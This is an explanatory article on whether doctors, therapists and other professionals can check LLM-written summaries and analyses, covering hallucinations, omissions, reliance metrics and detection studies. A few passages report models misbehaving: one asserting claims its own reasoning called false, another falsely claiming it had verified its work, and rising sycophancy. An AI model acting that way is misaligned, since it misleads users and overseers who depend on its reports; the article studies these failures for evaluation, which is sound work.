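# Whether professionals can verify the accuracy of analyses written by large language models

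## What it means to check a model's analysis

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Software companies have used these models to build tools for professionals. Some condense a long patient or client record into a page, some draft consultation notes, and others suggest diagnoses or answer research questions with references. Many of these tools first search a chosen set of documents and then have the model write from the passages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

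A model's analysis usually reads well whether or not it is right, and in medicine the doctor has to answer for it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of the bodies that license American doctors, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Physicians keep that responsibility even when they cannot explain how a system reached its recommendation. This protects patients only if doctors can tell a sound output from a faulty one in the time they have. Therapists, social workers, lawyers and researchers are in much the same position with the summaries and analyses they now receive.

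### Hallucinations, omissions and reliance

Some researchers define "hallucination" more broadly than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply the word to any misleading model-generated medical content. A narrower definition is more useful for studying how people check a model's output. Under this definition, a hallucination is content in the output that is false or unsupported by the source material. An omission is something important in the source material that the output leaves out. A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and readers need different methods to find omissions and hallucinations.

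Even the narrower definition covers errors that have to be checked against different evidence. A doctor can catch a wrong maximum dose by consulting the medical literature, but can catch a misreported patient record only by consulting the record itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a separate term, "input hallucination", for invented or materially misrepresented contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. Kim and colleagues describe a model that, working from a published case report, wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's findings in the emergency department. An irregular pulse is an ordinary finding, so a doctor who had not read the case would have no reason to question it.

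Verifying an output means checking it against evidence other than the output itself, so rereading a summary and finding it plausible is not verification. Experts can use their own knowledge as outside evidence, but it lets them catch only errors that contradict something they already know.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose that a tool suggested. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction. Somebody who rejected every output would never over-rely, but would get no benefit from the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a person may also accept a wrong output because nothing available to them would have revealed the error.

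### Three levels of checking

Ashoo divides the checking of a medical answer into three steps, which also apply in other professions. If a tool recommends a drug for an 82-year-old woman with kidney disease and cites three trials, a doctor can first check that the trials exist and contain the results claimed. This takes a few minutes and access to the papers, but little expertise.

The second level is interpretation. A trial may report the benefit that the tool quoted but have excluded patients over 75, or have measured a blood value when the question is survival. To notice this, the doctor has to read the methods and limitations as well as the result, so checking one sentence of the answer may mean reading a whole paper. The doctor also has to know the field well enough to recognise an overstatement.

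At the third level, the doctor asks whether the recommendation follows from the three trials together and whether it suits this woman. The recommendation can be wrong even if all three trials are genuine and the tool has described each of them fairly. The strongest evidence against it may be in a fourth trial that the answer does not cite, or the woman may already take a medicine that interacts with the drug. The doctor has no fixed list of evidence to check, and must understand each trial before weighing them against each other. Ashoo argues that the doctor may in effect need to reconstruct the whole argument independently, and it is then unclear how much work the tool has saved.

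This ranking by effort has exceptions. A cardiologist may see at a glance that a recommended dose is ten times too high, without opening any source. But an expert can catch an error this quickly only if the conclusion looks wrong, and hallucinations are troublesome largely because they look plausible.

Models have meanwhile improved at the level that is easiest to check. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracking the known weaknesses of language models found that the newest models almost never cite works that do not exist, but that the tendency to agree with the user had grown. This tendency matters most at the third level, because a professional who includes a hunch in the question may get it back as a conclusion.

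A reference that exists can still fail to support the claim it accompanies. Ashoo cites a 2026 evaluation of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, which found evidence-support rates of only 60% to 65%. All three models are older than those in use at the end of 2026, so these rates may well be out of date. They are still notably close, given that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 were released years apart. Ashoo finds relatively little direct evidence on whether physicians notice a faulty synthesis when every citation in it is accurate.

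### Why a model's explanation is not evidence

Most models will explain an answer on request, but the model generates the explanation too, and Ashoo warns against treating it as an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. A model can often write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so a doctor cannot verify the answer just by finding the explanation convincing.

Laboratories have documented several ways in which a model's account of itself can be wrong. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used instructions to push the model towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In some cases the model identified the claim as false in its written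 reasoning but asserted it in its answer anyway. The tests deliberately provoked this behaviour and used claims that the model treated as low in harm, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work. But they show that the answer a user receives can differ from the reasoning behind it.

A model's report that it has checked its work needs the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that the company selected to provoke misleading final reports, including claims of verification that never took place. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. Although Astra did clearly better on both tests,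 someone still has to verify a statement at the end of a summary that the tool has checked it against the record.

An explanation can save the reader time by naming the journal entry or trial on which a statement rests. The reader then knows where to look, and what they find there is the evidence for or against the statement.

### An invented example: a summary of a therapy client's journal

In an invented case, a client gives her therapist a journal for March, with 28 entries and about 9,000 words. An AI tool summarizes it in five sentences.

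| Sentence in the summary | What the journal contains |
|---|---|
| She started a new job at a public library at the beginning of March. | The entry of 2 March describes her first day at the library. |
| On 21 March she had a serious argument with her sister. | The argument took place on 12 March. |
| She turned down two dinners with her partner's friends because she fears their judgement. | She turned down both dinners and wrote that she was tired. No entry mentions a fear of judgement. |
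| She has slept badly since the middle of the month. | This is correct from 14 March on. The entry of 15 March adds that she stopped taking her antidepressant a week earlier. |
| Overall, she is withdrawing from people to protect herself from conflict. | No entry states this. Several entries fit it, and they fit other readings as well. |

The first sentence is a checkable fact. The therapist searches the journal for "library", finds the entry and is done in under a minute.

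Checking the date of the argument takes about as much effort, but the therapist may not think to do it because nothing about "21 March" looks odd. The argument actually happened two days before the bad nights began and might help to explain them. The wrong date puts it a week after they began, which makes a possible cause look like a possible effect.

In the third sentence, the dinners are easy to confirm, but the claim introduced by "because" is harder to check, since no single entry refutes it. A search for "judge" would miss a line such as "they all think I'm boring", so the therapist has to read every entry that might bear on the matter, which probably means the whole journal. That takes 36 minutes at 250 words a minute. Even then, the therapist learns only that the journal does not support the inference. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*,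 distinguishes between what somebody observed, inferred and verified, and points out that unverified does not mean false. The client may fear her partner's friends' judgement without having written it down, so the sensible next step is to ask her.

The closing interpretation is even harder to check, because no single passage could settle it. The therapist would have to interpret the month's entries independently, compare that reading with what the client has said in sessions, and decide whether withdrawal from conflict explains the entries better than exhaustion, low mood or the end of the medication. Another competent therapist might decide differently. The earlier errors also affect the interpretation, since the unsupported fear of judgement makes it look stronger than it is, and the omission of the antidepressant hides an alternative explanation.

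That missing fact is the most important thing in the journal, and the therapist cannot find it by reading the summary, however carefully. Suppose a second journal were identical except that the client never stopped her medication. The same five sentences would summarise it equally well, so any check that looks only at the summary must give the same verdict in both cases, and in one of them the verdict is wrong. A therapist who knows about the prescription might wonder why the summary doesn't mention it and open the journal, but only the journal would show that the client had stopped taking it. Links from each sentence to its source passage would not reveal the omission either, because no sentence in the summary mentions the medication.

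### How often current models get facts wrong

Current models have no single error rate, because each test measures something different. One widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience from the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without a web search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and questions the model declines to answer count as zero. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. That score means Mythos 5.1 answered at most 21.5% of the questions incorrectly. The share would be that high only if the model answered every question, getting the other 78.5% right, and would be lower if it declined any.

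Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" from the same benchmark, which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those where it declined to answer or stated that it lacked the answer. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still have a worse hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first on factual recall but only 15th on avoiding wrong answers. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported in November 2026 that Google's model had the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% right, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining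 55%) and did not answer the others it failed to get right.

OpenAI tests its models on real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates do not represent normal use. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* recommends Terra, a cheaper model, for high-volume office work. According to OpenAI's internal figures, reported in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), the share of Terra's responses with factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at a low reasoning setting.

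Error rates depend heavily on whether a test counts claims or whole responses. Citing OpenAI's system card, Aigazine reported that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A professional usually signs the whole document. If 0.8% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, a summary with 50 claims would contain at least one error about a third of the time. This is a rough estimate because real errors tend to cluster.

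Most benchmarks also give credit for a single correct try. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model did so on 92.4% of the questions and failed at least once on the rest, about one in thirteen. A clinician who sees a tool give good answers on a few familiar cases has not tested whether it gets such cases right every time.

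None of these figures gives the error rate of a record summary. The factual benchmarks have short questions with one correct answer, whereas a summary depends on a document given to the model. OpenAI also reports results on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks that resemble clinicians' own uses, where GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't give an error rate either.

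Anthropic's automated audit is closer to the therapist's problem. In about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, the company scored how much each model misrepresented its inputs and how much it omitted facts the user would clearly find important. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs significantly less than earlier models, but scored about the same as other recent models on omissions.

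## What checking costs and how reliance is measured

The therapist in the invented case could check every sentence of her summary, but only by reading the whole journal. Whether that is worth her time depends on what the check costs and what it is likely to prevent. A check pays when

(probability of an error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss if the error stays in) > cost of the check.

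Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to look up a dose, the tool gets 1% of doses wrong, and the look-up catches 90% of those errors. Checking is then worthwhile if a wrong dose would do harm equivalent to losing more than about 222 minutes (2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9)). Minutes are a crude measure of harm to a patient, but a dangerous dose clearly exceeds that threshold, and a slightly wrong date for an old appointment probably doesn't.

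The same reasoning applies to a whole tool, whose net value is the time it saves in drafting minus the time people spend reading and checking and the expected loss from remaining errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it after reading it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but sends out two wrong figures, so the first does better if each figure takes more than 14 minutes to correct later.

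Lijo applies this test to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants GPT-4, a much older model, for a task it handled badly. Consultants with the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so the model was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing 47 minutes.

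Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert reviewed every output, a model that wrote flawless drafts instantly would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

### Checking a summary of 40 claims

Suppose a summary of a patient's record contains 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the summary has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim. Checking every claim would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each.

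A busy doctor might instead check ten of the 40 claims at random, which takes five minutes. If the summary contains a single false claim, the sample will include it only a quarter of the time. Even if all ten claims are true, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the other 30 is false.

Checking a random sample doesn't help the doctor find more false claims per minute either. The full check finds 0.8 false claims on average and the sample finds 0.2, so both take 25 minutes for each false claim found. The doctor can do better by checking the claims where an error would do the most harm, such as doses and allergies, or those that look most likely to be wrong. Choosing the claims that look wrong works only if she can tell likely errors from true claims before checking them.

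Real errors tend to cluster, so one false claim is a good reason to check the others. Someone who checks all 40 claims may still miss an omission.

### Over-reliance as a response to costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people over-rely on AI partly by choice, whereas many researchers have attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. If this is right, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking easier.

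They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because participants could easily solve them without help. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but the researchers did not find the reduction they had also expected in medium mazes. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Participants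 also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, however faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words of praise, the reader still has to read the whole review, because it may end by calling the film terrible.

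Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's answers and confidence scores but no explanations. This fits well with the theory that explanations help when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations did so after the results were known, so it is not an independent test.

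The maze examples also show why interpretations are hard to check. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person needs to see the shortest path to each, not just a path to the recommended one. Similarly, a therapist given quotations that support "she is withdrawing from people" cannot verify that interpretation without also seeing the entries that favour other interpretations.

A newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives the theory some indirect support. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

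### Objections to the cost argument

A person can sensibly decide whether to check an AI's work only with a fair idea of how often it is wrong and how much effort checking takes. People often misjudge both. Lijo reanalysed a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The programmers misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also links poor reliance on AI to people overestimating their own competence.

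Lijo tested how a wrong belief about the error rate can affect reviewers, using AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. It corrected the error every time it looked up a relevant line, so the cause was too little checking. Human reviewers may behave differently, especially because the model's instructions included explicit costs.

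Another objection to the cost argument is that people sometimes skip a check without deciding to. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low, which fits the argument. But their attention also drifted while the agent worked. One participant recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", which sounds more like a lapse of attention than a decision not to check.

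The person who checks may also not be the one who bears the loss. A doctor who skips a two-minute look-up saves two minutes, but the patient takes most of the risk. The doctor may therefore weigh their own time and risk and still check far less than the inequality implies they should. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their mazes had low stakes, clear answers and unrealistically good explanations. Their experiments show that the effort of checking can change over-reliance, but not how much of the over-reliance in a clinic it explains.

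### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

People's own ratings of how much they rely on a tool are a poor measure of their actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI's advice. Researchers therefore need to observe how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs.

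One common test is to show people a mixture of the two and ask them to flag the wrong ones. A hit is a wrong output that they flag, and a false alarm is a right output that they flag. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. People who flag right and wrong outputs at the same rate have a d′ of zero, however many they flag. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.

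Suppose clinicians flag 55% of the wrong summaries and 40% of the right ones. The z values are 0.13 and −0.25, so d′ is about 0.38. The clinicians catch more than half of the errors, but the low d′ means they can barely tell wrong summaries from right ones, which the hit rate alone doesn't show.

The other measure is the response criterion, which describes how much evidence people want before they flag something. It is usually calculated as −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a higher value means greater reluctance to flag. With the same d′ of 0.38, more reluctant clinicians who flagged 20% of the correct summaries would catch 32% of the wrong ones. To catch 90% of the wrong ones, they would have to flag 82% of the correct ones. A warning to be careful can therefore raise the hit rate without making anyone better at recognising errors.

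A low d′ also limits how much time a doctor can save by checking only suspicious claims. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and she flags claims at the rates above, she flags 11 of the false claims and 392 of the true ones. Checking those 403 claims takes about 18 minutes per error found, compared with 25 minutes per error if she checks all 1,000, but it misses nine errors.

### Changing a wrong answer and keeping a right one

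When a tool recommends a diagnosis, researchers can also ask what the doctor thought before seeing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build their measures on this first answer. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a doctor followed the tool or simply agreed with it already. They count only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

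- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, among those where the user was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the user kept their own answer, among those where the user was right and the AI wrong.

Both should be as close to 100% as possible. In the following invented example, doctors diagnose 100 cases with one of two versions of a tool. The versions give the same advice, but version B presents it more persuasively.

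| First answers | Cases | Correct final answers, version A | Correct final answers, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 30 | 12 (RAIR 40%) | 24 (RAIR 80%) |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 10 | 8 (RSR 80%) | 4 (RSR 40%) |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 70 | 78 |

Version B raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, but doctors abandon six correct answers instead of two. Accuracy rises because the tool is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so deferring to it more often corrects more answers than it spoils. Among patients for whom the tool was wrong in 30 of the 40, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by eight points. An overall gain can hide a similar loss in a real trial. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistance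 corrected 110 wrong answers but overturned 23 right ones.

Version B has not made the doctors any better at recognising bad advice. If a doctor who keeps their own answer is counted as flagging the tool's answer as wrong, the hit rate is RSR and the false alarm rate is 100% minus RAIR. Both versions then give a d′ of about 0.59, and they differ only in the criterion, which is how readily doctors flag an answer. Doctors who accepted every recommendation would score 80%, the tool's accuracy, which is higher than their score with either version. Schemmer and colleagues therefore call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

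In their own experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR stayed at about 70%. This result is better than the one in the invented example because participants accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice. But they did not do significantly better with the AI than alone.

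Fok and Weld object that these measures can be unfair because they score each decision by its outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, yet these measures would count that as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person deferred when the AI was more likely to be right.

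RAIR and RSR also fit some professional tasks better than others. A doctor can record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's, but a therapist who has not read the journal has no initial summary to compare with the tool's. A long output can also be partly right, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a single verdict on the whole output may not describe it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used lay participants, so their results may not hold for professionals.

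### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

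*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts in how much evidence observers wanted, so the average shift may be overestimated. The shift was not reliably smaller among professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, than among novices.

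The effect was larger when observers learned after every image whether they had been right. Professionals seldom get such feedback on an AI summary they accept unchecked, which might weaken the effect. But someone who checks several claims in a row and finds them all correct does get this feedback, and may come to expect the next claim to be correct too.

Text differs from luggage images, so these results are only an analogy. Older research on vigilance also found that people miss rare signals more often, but it used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays visible until the expert moves on. A summary is closer to a screening image in this respect, because its reader can also decide when to stop looking.

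The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. A hospital could create such periods by planting errors in summaries, but staff might then spend more time on true claims. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can also help, which suggests that incentives affect misses here as they did in the mazes.

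### Whether better models mean fewer missed errors

The number of missed errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people miss. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and three in 1,000 images containing ten. The second set has 50 times fewer targets but only about 12 times fewer misses. If checking text works similarly, a better model would reduce the number of missed errors, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces errors overall.

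Lijo's mathematical model gives a less favourable result because reviewers in it can choose how long to check. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Correcting the error takes ten minutes, while missing it means 600 minutes of lost time. The reviewer knows the error rate and stops checking when another minute is no longer worth it.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking per draft | Share of errors missed | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts |
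|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends eight fewer minutes on each draft and misses as many errors as before. Missed errors become rarer only once the error rate drops below about 0.85%, where checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an organisation would have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors.

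The constant number of missed errors depends on the assumption that more checking always finds a little more. This assumption is a poor fit for 40 claims, because a doctor can finish checking them. It is more plausible for omissions in a long record, where she cannot be sure she has found everything important.

Missed errors can even increase if trust grows faster than accuracy. Suppose a new language model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer believes the new rate is 0.2%. In Lijo's model, this reviewer stops checking and lets through 20 errors per 1,000 drafts, more than twice as many as a reviewer who knows the old language model's 10% error rate would let through.

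The remaining errors may also be harder to find. There are already signs of this, as the newest models rarely invent references, which are easy to check, but their progress on omissions is less clear. If finding an error takes 15 minutes instead of five, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 2.5%. At a rate just below that, nearly 25 errors per 1,000 drafts could go uncaught.

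## Tests of whether professionals can spot errors

Researchers measure how many errors professionals catch by giving them outputs with known errors that either experts found beforehand or the researchers planted. Almost all of these tests come from medicine, and several used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Trainees judging exam answers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, had GPT-4o answer and explain 386 questions from a Chinese exam in general medicine. Senior general practitioners then checked the answers and explanations. They found 87 errors, all made by GPT-4o itself: 74 wrong answers and 13 right answers with faulty explanations.

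The researchers showed 137 trainee general practitioners a mixture of these answers, half of them faulty. The trainees marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers held the test in group sessions to stop the trainees from looking anything up, so they had to rely on their own knowledge.

The trainees judged 55.0% of the answers correctly, and their mean d′ was 0.39, where zero is chance. A trainee who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. The median trainee accepted 86% of the sound answers but rejected only 26% of the faulty ones. Zhou and colleagues count an accepted sound answer as a "hit", so readers could mistake the 86% hit rate for the share of errors caught.

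The trainees were reluctant to reject anything, but rejecting more items would hardly have improved their accuracy. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell correct items from incorrect ones, was 0.39. At that level, the best possible score is about 58% when half the items are correct.

On the exam as a whole, about 77% of GPT-4o's answers were sound. If the trainees had judged all 386 answers, accepting and rejecting them at the same rates, they would have been right about 72% of the time. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer, because nearly two-thirds of the answers they rejected would have been sound.

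GPT-4o did worst on the part of the exam with clinical cases, where experts judged 44.2% of its answers correct. The trainees' judgements of its answers were also less accurate on this part than on the rest of the exam. Trainees who often used AI applied stricter standards, but this does not mean that they were better at telling which answers were wrong.

### Doctors reviewing drafts and summaries

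Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment that was closer to ordinary use than tests that ask doctors for a verdict on every answer. Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to review and edit the drafts.

Four drafts contained planted errors. One had a misspelt drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

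PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the AI-generated drafts that contained errors. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed ketoacidosis in a child who had textbook signs of it.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that somebody has verified it.

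Ashoo reports an even lower detection rate from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Ashoo does not mention whether the researchers had warned the clinicians to expect hallucinations, nor how many true statements the clinicians flagged. Without the second figure, their d′ is unknown.

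Clinicians were no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This does not fit the argument that people check more when an error would do more harm. One possible reason is that nobody comes to harm in a simulation. But the clinicians may also have tried harder in the serious cases and failed because they had no way of recognising the errors, in which case a reminder to be careful would not help.

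Readers miss a great deal even with the source in front of them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians each reviewed 25 medical documents and their summaries from a language model, with automatic warnings for about half of the documents. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary.

Without the warnings, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. A review took 11 minutes on average. The clinicians co-wrote the study, so they had unusually good reason to check carefully. Even so, the 47% may overstate how many hallucinations they recognized, because one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and may have removed false sentences without noticing they were false.

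### Tests of senior specialists

Experienced radiologists had the highest detection rate. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports with errors added to them, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. GPT-4, a model from 2023, caught 82.7%.

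These results are weaker evidence about AI-written analyses than they appear. A reader can catch a spelling mistake from the text alone, or notice that a report places the same fracture first in the left wrist and then in the right, but a well-written false statement gives no such clue. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report, while the clinicians spent 11 minutes on each summary and its source.

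In a newer test, *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists logged every error they could find in chest and abdominal reports. Two of them read each report, without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2, or 60% to 84% of the number planted. The detection rate could be lower, since some of the logged errors may not have been planted.

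The radiologists also raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. The general practice trainees rejected 14% of sound answers and caught only about a quarter of the faulty ones. Specialists can therefore avoid low detection rates when they know their task is to find errors and have time to do it.

The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. A doctor editing a draft might notice such an error and choose to leave it. Studies that count uncorrected errors may therefore overstate how many errors people fail to notice. However, this is unlikely to explain why 15 of 20 doctors left in such a serious error as ketoacidosis being described as a stomach bug.

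### Why the detection rates differ

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published detection rates for human readers, which range from about 25% to 92%. The paper relates this spread to the task and to whether readers had the source document at hand. No study varies all the likely causes, so comparisons between studies can only suggest which matter most.

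The trainees, who had to judge every answer, caught a smaller share of errors than Biro's doctors, who were only editing drafts. The two groups differed in experience and saw different errors, so this does not show that requiring a judgment on every item is useless. The requirement should help, because it keeps readers from skimming past an error. But it cannot supply knowledge that readers lack, and the trainees had only their own knowledge to rely on.

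The share of outputs with errors does not explain this difference either. Half of the trainees' answers were faulty, compared with four of the doctors' 18 drafts. People usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, detection could be worse in practice, because a good current tool may produce faulty drafts far less often than four times in 18.

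Field studies could settle whether professionals can spot errors, but most have not measured this. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of deployed tools for drafting consultation notes focus on documentation time and the burden on clinicians, and do not measure whether clinicians catch the errors in those notes.

The type of error seems to matter mainly because it determines what evidence a professional needs to spot it. Fox and colleagues note that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Those doctors could see the patient's message and knew which symptoms are dangerous, so they could notice when a reply ignored an emergency. The therapist in the invented example would have had to open the journal to get such evidence.

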